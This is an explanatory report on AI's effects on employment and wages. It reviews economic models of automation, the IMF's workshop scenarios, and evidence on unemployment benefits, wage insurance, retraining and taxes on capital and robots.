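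Some participants at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok hoped that cheap AI would help people start businesses. Liu reports that Thailand has added a simple AI assistant to the mobile payment apps of nearly a million small merchants, to help them manage stock and calculate profits. The assistant may well make existing merchants more productive, but it is less clear whether a laid-off office worker could earn a comparable living by becoming one, because a new food stall would also need enough customers.

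### What a direct test would need

The obvious way to test whether workers exposed to AI are moving into other jobs is to ask those who lost their jobs how long they were out of work, what they do now and what they earn. The US government runs a similar survey every two years, covering people who lost jobs in the previous three years. It records their old and new occupations and their pay, but it doesn't list AI among the reasons for losing a job, which include plant closures and abolished positions. People laid off in 2026 will not appear until the January 2028 survey.

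Data on unemployment claims are available quickly and show when people stop receiving benefits. But someone may stop because they found a job, ran out of benefits or retired, and the data alone often don't show which. They also leave out graduates who have never worked and most freelancers.

A better test would link records of which firms used AI, for which tasks and from what date, to records of the people whose jobs involved those tasks. It would follow those people for several years, including any who left, and compare their pay, hours and occupations with those of similar workers at firms that had not adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard's study of chatbot users showed that Denmark has most of the necessary records, but their results end in December 2024.

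People whom employers never hired are harder to trace, because employment records don't show the jobs people didn't get. Researchers could link education records to later tax records, then compare accounting graduates of 2019 with those of 2025 to see how many found work in accounting, how many went elsewhere and at what pay. They would still have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of interest rates and everything else that changed between the two years.

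Even with better records, it will take years to learn whether workers who lose exposed jobs face a lasting loss of pay. The studies of American layoffs measured losses six years or more after the layoff, when temporary difficulties had mostly passed and the remaining gap in pay looked permanent. Someone who lost an exposed job in autumn 2026 will reach that point in 2032.

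## Could displaced workers still be absorbed if AI keeps improving?

Many displaced workers could probably find some kind of work, but economists' models offer little reason to expect that it would pay as well as the work they lost. Pay would depend largely on how easily AI can replace people and how scarce computing power remains. Past recoveries don't prove that wages will hold up, because in some of these models wages rise for a long time before they fall.

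### Who will do the new tasks?

The argument that displaced workers will find other work, as they have before, depends on new tasks. Automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators but couldn't type letters, so young women could become typists instead. Berg and colleagues describe an early model by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which wages rise in the long run as long as new tasks that only people can do appear as fast as machines take over old ones.

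Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason to doubt that displaced workers will get the new tasks. They study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can, and they break work into much smaller pieces than a job description does. The new task of writing prompts for AI, for example, consists of deciding what to ask for, writing the request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots existed. If AI can do every piece, it can do a new task as soon as someone invents it.

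The automation of telephone exchanges is a poor precedent for AI in general, because AI can also take over the jobs that displaced workers move into. But this argument applies fully only to AI that has no important gaps in its abilities. If AI can write a report but can't tell which of an insurer's files are unreliable, a person still has to check the files.

New tasks can also arrive too late for displaced workers. Retirement can absorb a slow decline, but if one worker in forty retires each year and an occupation loses half its work in five years, retirement accounts for only one-eighth of its workers, and another three-eighths have to leave some other way. Retraining takes time, and Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants in the IMF's December 2025 workshop doubted it would be reliable if the occupations people train for are also shrinking.

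### Comparative advantage, with numbers

Employers may still have a reason to hire people even if AI becomes better at everything. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, mention a common comparison in which AGI is to people as people are to ants. Some economists reply that people and AGI could still trade usefully, because an AI busy with one job can't do another at the same time. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in the nineteenth century to explain trade between countries.

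Suppose an insurer uses AI and a clerk for two kinds of work.

| In one hour | Claims settled | or calls answered | Claims given up per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Clerk | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The AI system is fifty times as fast as the clerk at claims and ten times as fast at calls. The insurer has ten hours of AI capacity a day and has to answer 40 calls. Without the clerk, the AI spends two hours on calls and settles 800 claims in the other eight. If the clerk spends eight hours answering 16 of the calls, the AI has 48 more minutes for claims, enough to settle another 80. The clerk could have settled only 16 claims in those eight hours, so the clerk's time is much better spent on calls.

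The example also shows that the principle guarantees little about pay. Each hour of the clerk's work saves six minutes of AI time. If AI capacity costs $200 an hour, the insurer will pay the clerk at most $20 an hour. If the price of AI falls to $50 an hour, the insurer will pay at most $5. The clerk's comparative advantage in calls is the same, and both sides could still gain from a deal at $4 an hour. But the clerk may not be able to live on that, and a minimum wage law may forbid the deal.

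The 80 extra claims also depend on the insurer having only ten hours of AI. If it can cheaply rent another 48 minutes, it doesn't need the clerk. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using certain leading AI models has fallen by more than 99 percent. A 99 percent fall would cut the clerk's maximum pay from $20 an hour to 20 cents.

Computing power may stay scarce for longer than this suggests. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that ordinary processors' performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in the decade to 2004, but only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite a computer vision study that estimated employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.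 Language models may spread faster than computer vision, since one rented model can do many office tasks.

### What AI would leave to people

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model with Acemoglu, works out what could happen to wages when AI can do all valuable work. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and supplementary if it can. Energy, logistics and science are likely bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and perhaps judging are supplementary.

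Restrepo concludes that AI will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, even the kinds in which people have a comparative advantage. If people alone produced the energy while AI did the science, the amount of science would grow with computing power but the amount of energy wouldn't, and growth would stall. To prevent this, some computing power has to go to energy as well. From then on, the computing needed to replace a worker sets a ceiling on pay:

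$$\text{wage} \leq \text{value of a unit of computing} \times \text{units needed to do the worker's job}$$

For the clerk, that is $200 times a tenth of an hour, or $20. In Restrepo's model the ceiling doesn't fall to zero, because computing always has other valuable uses. People doing supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than the ceiling. Their work stays human because so many people are available to do it that wages are too low to justify using computing power instead. A job that AI never takes over can therefore still pay poorly.

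Workers' share of income would also shrink towards zero, even if their wages held steady. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of computing and the economy has another 100 units in its data centres. Workers then receive half of all income. If the data centres grow to 9,900 units, their share falls to 1 percent.

The ceiling might not apply to services that customers value because a person provides them. Restrepo is sceptical, and asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI one were always available, knew them perfectly and never got tired. Thompson and colleagues answer with the example of sport, where spectators care about human struggle and achievement, so a faster machine can't replace a sprinter, however much computing power it has.

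Work that people want only from other people could support more workers if people spent a larger share of their income on it. Suppose national income is 100, wages are 60, and people spend 5 percent of their income on such work. It would pay 5 in wages, and national income would have to grow twelvefold before this work alone paid as much as all workers earn now. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when AI can do everything. But a claims clerk can't easily become a judge or a professional athlete, so the new earnings might go to other people.

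### How long could wages stay low?

In the 2018 model by Berg and colleagues, wages usually recover from automation, but the recovery can take most of a career. The model distinguishes "robots", a term that includes AI, from traditional capital such as buildings and vehicles. Robots compete with workers, while traditional capital makes both more productive. When robots improve, the following happens:

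1. Firms use more robots. This has much the same effect as a sudden increase in the number of workers, so wages fall.
2. Returns on capital rise, and its owners invest more. At first they may put so much into robots that they neglect buildings and other equipment.
3. Eventually they build up traditional capital too, which raises demand for workers until wages pass their old level.

Workers in the model spend everything they earn, so they own none of the capital that is gaining value. Whether their wages fall at first depends on how easily firms can substitute robots for them. Wages fall if

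$$\sigma_{\text{robots}} > \frac{\sigma_{\text{capital}}}{\theta}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{robots}}$ is the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers, $\sigma_{\text{capital}}$ is the elasticity between traditional capital and labour of either kind, and $\theta$ is traditional capital's share of costs. With the paper's main values of 0.5 and 0.35, wages fall if the elasticity for robots is above about 1.4. Rough calculations from past data put it between 2 and 3.3, and better AI would probably raise it.

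When robots can replace workers more easily, wages fall further at first but rise more in the end. In one version of the model, people can move freely to tasks that robots can't do, and robots become three times as productive. With an elasticity of substitution of 2.5, wages drop by up to 5 percent and take 27 years to return to their starting level, but end up about 20 percent higher. With an elasticity of 5, they drop by 21 percent and take 38 years to recover, but end up 71 percent higher. Even in the faster recovery, someone who is 40 when wages start to fall would be 67 by the time they recovered. In other simulations, the low-wage period ranges from 12 years to well over 50.

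If robots are perfect substitutes for workers, wages never recover. In a simulation of this case, wages end up 13 percent lower, while capital owners' income grows without limit.

Berg and colleagues also examined the argument that richer customers will create enough other work. They first assumed that robots replace only low-skill workers, whose wages then fell by 26 to 56 percent while skilled workers' wages rose. They then added a part of the economy that robots can't enter, such as home nursing or yoga teaching. Displaced workers crowded into it and held down pay there, and low-skill workers did even worse than without it, except in the very long run. Their wages rose only when robots improved slightly and were not very good substitutes for people, and then by only a few percent.

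This test is somewhat unfair to the optimists because it assumes that spending on the protected services grows only in line with income. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that people shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. If those services still need people, a larger shift would raise demand for workers by more than in the model.

### Wages as automation nears completion

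Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic about what happens when machines can do almost everything. In their model, machines take over the simplest tasks first, and workers move to the tasks that remain. Automation raises wages at first because it makes the economy more productive, but later lowers them because workers are competing for fewer and fewer tasks.

Workers earn more than machines for the same task only while they are scarce, which requires

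$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

where $K$ is the amount of capital, $L$ the amount of labour and $\Phi$ the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, workers stay scarce until machines can do 91 percent of tasks. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages rise rapidly until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and then lose about 85 percent of their value before the share reaches 91 percent.

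If this is right, two centuries of wages rising alongside automation are weak evidence that they will keep rising, because the model predicts the same rise whether or not a collapse follows.

Investment can postpone or prevent the collapse, since more capital makes workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh, who simulated four cases, point out that if automation is slow enough, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever.

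| Case | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

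With the paper's starting values, a collapse cuts wages from about 1.4 to 0.5, a fall of nearly two-thirds. The 20 and 5 years are illustrative. They come from a forecast that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, and the model leaves out the time firms need to reorganise. Even under business as usual, wages can eventually fall if production depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as rare minerals. When Korinek and Suh added such a resource, wages peaked after about ten years.

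Restrepo is more optimistic, finding that total wages in an economy with AGI are at least as high as they were before it. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much. But he compares AGI with an economy that has no computing at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages are the same under full automation as under no automation. Wages collapse in that model because today's partly automated economy pays more than either. For a similar reason, Thompson and colleagues object that workers may not gain from here on.

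Restrepo concedes that the argument can fail if the zone must compete with AI companies for land or energy. The argument also concerns total wages, so some workers could lose heavily even if it holds.

These models leave out the search for a new job. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a market in which 300 people and a practically unlimited number of AI systems apply for the same vacancies. With AI priced at 70 percent of the human wage, firms dismissed about 22 people per run. About 94 percent of them found work again at some point, yet 12 fewer people ended up employed than would have been without AI, because AI also won openings that people would otherwise have filled. Wages are fixed and the other numbers are invented, so the simulation can't predict actual losses. It does show that most dismissed workers can find new jobs even when AI reduces the total number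 of people employed.

### The IMF's two scenarios

At the IMF's workshop, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts worked in six groups to consider what could happen over five years if AI improves as fast as the heads of leading AI companies expect. They first discussed what would follow if governments changed nothing, and then how governments might respond.

Both scenarios assume that AI matches human experts within five years and, with the help of robots, can do most mental and physical work by the early 2030s. This is much faster than most economic forecasts assume. The scenarios differ in how quickly firms and governments adopt the technology.

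In the baseline scenario, adoption is uneven. Many countries restrict AI and protect jobs, licensing rules keep human workers in some services, and firms struggle to use the new systems. Investors lose patience in 2027 when returns disappoint. Displacement is still widespread, especially among young workers. Some people give up looking for work and leave the labour force, so the unemployment rate would understate the damage. Others may move to countries where employers still need people for the same tasks.

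In the "runaway diffusion" scenario, AI spreads through most industries with few restrictions. AI agents speed up its adoption, robots build more robots, and some firms operate with few employees or none. Job losses are larger and come earlier. Many people still have paid work, but employers increasingly see them as optional. Households that lose their income default on loans, which strains banks and could spread the losses to firms that AI did not directly affect.

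The exercise did not estimate how many jobs would disappear in either case. Its participants were asked to explore difficult possibilities and assumed rapid progress in AI, so their conclusions are not evidence that it will happen. The assumption about robots is especially important. At the same workshop, Ioana Marinescu presented research with Konrad Körding in which AI takes over work that people can do remotely and workers move into physical jobs. Wages may rise at first and fall later as those jobs become crowded, but they are unlikely to collapse without a major structural change. Capable robots would be such a change, because they could do the physical jobs too.

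AI has kept improving rapidly since the workshop and can now finish day-long tasks, which is consistent with what both scenarios assume. Its use at work has grown much less. In the surveys that Meng and Chen analysed, Americans used generative AI for at most about 6 percent of their working hours up to mid-2026. US unemployment was still low in November, and the fall in job postings in Asia for work exposed to AI had paused.

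The labour market therefore looks more like the baseline scenario. Young Americans have missed out on jobs exposed to AI while older workers have kept theirs, which also fits that scenario. One year is too short to rule out the runaway scenario, since firms could adopt AI much faster once they have learned to rely on it for longer tasks. An early sign of this would be a rise in layoffs of experienced workers across many industries at once, without a recession to explain it.

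## What does the IMF propose for those who lose, and does it work?

The IMF wants governments to give displaced workers better benefits and more help finding work, and to tax capital income more heavily. It advises against a special tax on AI. American studies suggest that payments to people who take lower-paid jobs help, as do some kinds of training. But benefits replace only a fraction of what a long-serving worker can lose, and the most successful training programmes choose their trainees carefully.

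### The Fund's advice since 2024

The fullest version of the advice is in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, a Staff Discussion Note by Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues from June 2024. It recommends that governments extend unemployment insurance to more people, including the self-employed, and let workers keep their entitlements when they change jobs. Even in advanced economies, only about half of unemployed people receive benefits. The note also recommends active labour-market programmes (public help to find work, such as training and job-search assistance) and education that adults can return to throughout their careers. Singapore, for example, offers every adult grants for training.

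They used a model to study when benefits should rise. In the model, automation gradually eliminates a fifth of the jobs in one sector over about 15 years. Wages eventually rise by about 15 percent, but unemployment rises for a while because people need time to change sectors. A temporary increase in benefits, starting once unemployment is more than 1 percentage point above normal, worked better than a permanent increase, which discouraged people from looking for work.

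The modeled benefit increases were small. If unemployment rose 3 percentage points above normal, the temporary rule would raise benefits from, for example, 50 percent of former pay to 51.8 percent, so the model is better evidence on when to raise benefits than on how much to raise them. It also assumes that another sector still needs workers.

The advice has changed little since. In October 2026 Georgieva again recommended unemployment insurance, retraining and taxes that don't "excessively favor or impede automation". She also wanted firms to be free to recruit the people they need, with support for the workers they displace. The main addition is support that does not depend on having had a job, which participants proposed at the IMF's December 2025 workshop. Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants also worried that stigma and complicated procedures can stop people from claiming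 help they are entitled to.

### The dispute over a robot tax

Supporters of a tax on robots or AI argue that employers don't pay the full cost of replacing workers. An insurer that saves $1,000 a year by replacing a clerk has a reason to do it, even if the clerk loses far more and taxpayers fund the clerk's benefits. A tax would prevent the replacements that save employers least. Brollo and colleagues cite several models in which such a tax makes people better off overall, at least while workers are adjusting. In one, by Costinot and Werning, the best rate is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's price.

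The IMF economists' objections to a tax on AI are mostly practical. A tax office would have to decide which software replaces people and which helps them, and the same program can do both. Firms could avoid the tax by relabeling what they buy or running their AI from another country. The tax would also slow productivity growth, including in work where AI helps people.

Brollo and colleagues simulated a temporary tax on automation that replaced a wage tax as the source of funding for unemployment benefits. When workers found it very hard to change jobs, the automation tax limited unemployment and made people better off overall, although average wages were lower. When changing jobs was easier, the tax tended to do harm. Brollo and colleagues accept that faster disruption than in the past would strengthen the case for an automation tax, but they still recommend against one because of the practical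 problems. Participants in the 2025 workshop, who considered very fast disruption, also advised governments to avoid robot taxes.

Taxes already influence the choice between people and software. Suppose a clerk's salary is 50,000 dollars and software that does the same work costs 54,000. Without payroll taxes, the clerk is cheaper. A payroll tax of 15 percent, roughly the US rate, raises the employer's cost to 57,500, making the software cheaper. A 3.7 percent tax on the software would raise its price to about 56,000, still less than the clerk costs, so it would not save the job.

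Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, discuss abolishing the US payroll tax. They warn that this would weaken the principle that workers earn their pensions through contributions, which helps to protect those pensions politically.

The IMF would rather remove tax breaks than add a new tax. Brollo and colleagues found that Germany, Singapore, the United States and a few other economies tax investment in software and computers more lightly than investment in buildings. Most countries, especially developing ones, do the opposite, which may slow the spread of AI where it would be useful. Taxing both kinds of investment equally would therefore make automation more expensive in the United States and cheaper in much of the developing world.

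### When wages become profits

When income moves from wages to more lightly taxed profits, as in the earlier example of a falling labour share, the loss of revenue depends on the gap between the two tax rates. If total income stays the same,

$$\text{lost revenue} = \text{income moved} \times (\text{tax rate on wages} - \text{tax rate on profits})$$

In advanced economies, average tax rates on labour and capital were similar in the early 1980s. By 2018, according to Brollo and colleagues, the rate on capital was almost 10 percentage points lower than the rate on labour. With a gap of 10 points, a government loses 10 billion dollars in tax revenue for every 100 billion that moves from wages to profits.

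The gap can be wider when AI replaces high earners. Dynan and colleagues assume that the US government would collect about 15 percent of the extra capital income from AI, compared with an average tax rate of 25.9 percent for the best-paid fifth of households. If a bank replaced analysts who earn a total of $1 million and its owners kept all of it as profit, tax revenue would fall from $259,000 to $150,000, or by 42 percent. Profits would have to rise by $1.73 million to bring in as much tax as the salaries did. The loss in revenue would be smaller if the bank replaced clerks, who pay lower rates of income tax.

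Economic growth could more than make up for this. In the most severe scenario that Dynan and colleagues examined, AI adds 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, permanently displaces many workers and sends all the extra income to owners of capital. After 30 years, US federal debt is still lower than in official projections by 49 percent of GDP. If high earners' wages shared in the gains, it would be lower by 94 percent of GDP. The shift to capital therefore cuts the improvement almost in half, before any extra government spending on people who lost their jobs.

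Brollo and colleagues recommend taxing capital gains more effectively, sharing information about offshore accounts and considering an extra tax on unusually high profits. These measures would also limit the growth of wealth inequality. The main difficulty is that profits can move abroad more easily than workers. Workshop participants expected higher corporate taxes to replace only part of the lost revenue, with the worst shortfalls in countries that import most of their AI.

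Developing countries generally tax capital income more heavily than labour income, so a shift in income from wages to profits could raise their revenue, but only if they can tax those profits. That is difficult when a foreign software company earns them.

### How much of the loss do benefits replace?

The clerk in the earlier example earned 50,000 dollars, spent six months without work and then took a job that paid 15 percent less. US unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Wage insurance covers part of the difference when a worker's new job pays less than the old one. A former US scheme paid half the difference for up to two years to workers aged 50 and over. The table assumes the clerk is at least 50 and no cap applies.

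| Part of the clerk's ten-year loss | Amount lost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Six months without pay | $25,000 | $12,500 from unemployment insurance |
| Lower pay, first two years back at work | $15,000 | $7,500 from wage insurance |
| Lower pay, the remaining seven and a half years | $56,250 | none |
| Total | $96,250 | $20,000 |

Together, the two schemes would replace about a fifth of the loss. They could be worth more if they also helped people find better jobs or return to work sooner.

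Brollo and colleagues tested the first possibility using the spread of industrial robots in the United States between 2000 and 2007. Where unemployment benefits were more generous than in the median state, robots lowered local wages about two-thirds less than elsewhere. The difference was largest for workers without a degree. More generous benefits did not change how many jobs were lost. Generous cash assistance for poor families also seemed to prevent most of the increase in poverty that robots would otherwise have caused.

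They think generous benefits give people time to find work that suits their skills. That is plausible, but states with generous benefits differ from others in many ways, and Card and colleagues found that severance pay did not noticeably raise later earnings. Unemployment insurance also helps people pay their rent while they look for work, which is a reason to have it even if it doesn't lead to better jobs.

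The evidence for wage insurance is stronger. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) examines the former US scheme, which was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost jobs because of international trade. The paper compares workers just old enough to qualify with similar workers who were slightly too young. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job in the first two years and had higher total earnings in the long run.

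This was largely because they returned to work sooner. If the clerk starts the 42,500-dollar job two months earlier, she earns about 7,100 dollars in that time, almost as much as the insurance pays. Hyman, Kovak and Leive, in *Wage Insurance* (2024), report that the scheme saved the government money because people collected fewer other benefits and paid more tax.

The higher long-run earnings are evidence against critics' worry that wage insurance encourages people to accept bad jobs and stay in them. Age alone doesn't seem to explain the result. NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* charts no comparable gain for workers who were ineligible at any age because the government had rejected their claims for trade assistance. An earlier study of Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), suggests that wage insurance and the programme's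 training may have had similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

These results are for people of about 50 who had lost jobs to trade, so younger office workers might respond differently. The scheme's authorisation has also lapsed, and nobody who lost a job after June 2022 is eligible. If a new scheme were limited to people who lost jobs to AI, officials would have to establish whether AI caused each job loss, which is often impossible. Opening it to everyone who is laid off would avoid that problem but cost more.

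Neither kind of insurance helps young people who never got a first job. Brollo and colleagues acknowledge that rules on minimum contributions usually exclude newcomers. Training can help both them and people whose old skills have lost their value.

### Does retraining raise pay?

The results for ordinary public training are mixed. In the largest American randomised trial, the research firm Mathematica assigned about 36,000 jobseekers in 28 areas to three groups between 2011 and 2013. One could get counselling and money for training, another counselling without the money, and the third only basic services. After 30 months, people offered money for training earned no more than those offered counselling alone, though counselling did raise earnings compared with basic services. Many people in the other groups found training elsewhere, so the trial tested extra public funding more than training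 itself.

A more recent and more encouraging study, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), deals directly with AI. It used records from the main US public training programme from 2012 to 2023 to compare about 108,000 cases of training with similar jobseekers who received only job-search help. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common exposed occupations in the sample (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

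Trainees from exposed occupations earned about 1,470 dollars more per quarter than the comparison group, or 5,880 more a year, compared with average previous earnings of about 40,000 (all in 2010 dollars). Those who trained for other jobs highly exposed to AI gained only about 1,040 per quarter, 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. This is a reason to be cautious about sending every displaced clerk on an AI course. Even so, in 25 to 40 percent of occupations, workers who moved to more AI-intensive jobs received higher pay.

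The study measured earnings for only three quarters after training and included only people with earnings in every quarter, so it can't show whether training helps people find work. Caseworkers decided who could train, and they may have chosen people who would have done better anyway.

In a revised version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for workers from exposed occupations had grown from about 1,000 dollars per quarter before 2020 to 3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute most of the increase to people moving into less exposed work. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), which uses 23 million records of the same programme from 2017 to 2023, finds instead that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation and that many returned to their old field.

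Both results could be right, because the two studies measure different things. The larger study ranks jobs by how routine they are, and most of its records must be for people who received help other than training, since the programme paid for only about 1.7 million courses in twelve years. Training may help the minority who get it move into a different kind of work, while most participants return to the kind of work they did before.

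The timing of the gains is more worrying, because Hyman and colleagues found that the gains came mostly from years when employers were short of staff. The randomised trial took place when unemployment was much higher, which may be one reason it found no benefit from training money. If AI reduces hiring in many occupations at once, training could become less effective just as more people need it. However, Card and colleagues' review of more than 200 evaluations suggests that such programmes work better when jobs are scarce, so the question isn't settled.

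Gains can also fade. Dynan and colleagues cite Hyman's study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program of training and other support. Participants earned more over the following decade, but the annual gain had shrunk by the end of it. Hyman suggests that technology kept changing which skills employers wanted.

### Can the best programmes grow?

The best results come from programmes that train people for a particular industry where local employers need staff. Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-wage workers (*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, 2021). The programmes screen applicants, teach them the job and how to behave at work, and give them other support. They raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent, largely by getting people into better-paid occupations and industries. For someone earning 25,000 dollars a year, that would be an extra 3,000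 to 8,500 dollars.

The gains appear in the year after training. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, summarises the same evidence in *Sectoral Employment Programs as a Path to Quality Jobs* and reports that the gains persisted wherever researchers followed people for longer.

But the trials test the effect on applicants who passed the screening. A programme that had to accept everyone laid off from an insurance company would take in people who were less motivated or had much less aptitude for the new job. Some would be former clerks who had earned more than the usual participants, so the jobs on offer might not pay more than their old ones.

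A larger programme could also run out of good jobs. Suppose 200 people want 60 jobs at local hospitals. Without training, each half gets 30. A programme trains 100 of them at random, and they get 45 of the jobs, leaving 15 for the rest. Researchers comparing the two groups would conclude that training raised people's chances of getting a job by 30 percentage points, even though the hospitals still hired 60 people. Everyone could gain if the hospitals had vacancies they couldn't fill, which is why successful programmes work closely with employers. But few local industries could take thousands of former clerks in one year.

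The United States still has room to expand training and employment services, since its public spending on them is less than a fifth of the advanced-economy average relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues favour courses short enough for people to retrain again later. Counselling is the easiest service to expand because it costs less than training and doesn't require guessing which occupations will grow.

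### Countries that cannot pay

Georgieva concedes that "with debt already high, policymakers will need to make hard choices". The choices are hardest in poor countries. Brollo and colleagues note that in most emerging and developing economies, unemployment benefits reach very few people and governments rely mainly on cash assistance for the poor. Displaced workers who turn to informal work may not count as unemployed.

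Developing countries may have more to gain from insurance, because their workers have smaller savings. Brollo and colleagues simulated two responses to automation in a developing economy. The larger response, in place within two and a half years, reduced unemployment and hardship much more than the smaller one, whose training and job-search help took five years to arrive. The countries that would benefit most from the larger response are often the least able to afford it.

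The IMF suggests using digital records and payments to reach informal workers quickly. This can cut the cost of finding and paying people, but the government still needs money for the payments. Barhoumi and colleagues accept that existing debts will limit what low-income countries can do and advise them to choose their priorities carefully. This is sensible advice for a finance ministry, but it leaves many displaced workers without support.

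### The Fund's own record

Trade unions and campaign groups say the IMF has helped weaken the protections it now recommends. The International Trade Union Confederation has long criticised the IMF's advice to loosen rules on dismissal and collective bargaining. In 2023, Human Rights Watch examined 38 IMF loan programmes and concluded that most promoted austerity that put people's economic and social rights at risk. The same year, Oxfam questioned whether the minimum levels of social spending in such programmes were a "fig leaf" for austerity.

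The Fund argues in its defence that governments usually ask for a loan when they have run out of money and would have to make cuts anyway, and that the minimums protect spending on the poor. This is a fair answer for a country that nobody else will lend to, but it is less convincing where the minimum is low or the government misses it.

The order in which governments carry out the IMF's advice on AI matters, because they can make dismissal easier by passing one law, while better unemployment benefits cost money every year. If a government eases dismissal first and a debt crisis then prevents it from improving benefits, workers lose protection and get nothing in return. Critics therefore have good reason to ask for the benefits first. Participants in the IMF's own workshop were friendlier to organised labour than the Fund's reputation suggests, and described unions and industry-wide bargaining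 as a way to give workers a say in how firms adopt AI.

### If there are too few jobs

All these schemes work best when displaced workers can find another job. Wage insurance pays nothing until they do, US unemployment benefits usually stop after six months, and training is of little use if nobody is hiring. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, argues that the US system was not designed for major structural changes in the labour market. The workshop's participants thought that insurance linked to employment would become less effective if AI spread quickly, and that extreme cases could increase pressure for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

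Brollo and colleagues advised against a basic income in 2024, because job losses were not widespread and existing programmes protected people at lower cost. But they thought governments might need unconditional payments if human work became increasingly unnecessary. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American 15,000 dollars a year would cost more than 5 trillion dollars, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest.

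Governments could also create jobs. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey in which 12,000 Americans were asked how people should get an income if machines did almost all paid work. Of the respondents, 39 percent preferred a guaranteed public job and 31 percent preferred a monthly payment to every adult. Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs in care for children and older people, which needs little equipment and which many families can't afford. These jobs might pay less than office work, but displaced workers would not have to wait for a private employer to start hiring.
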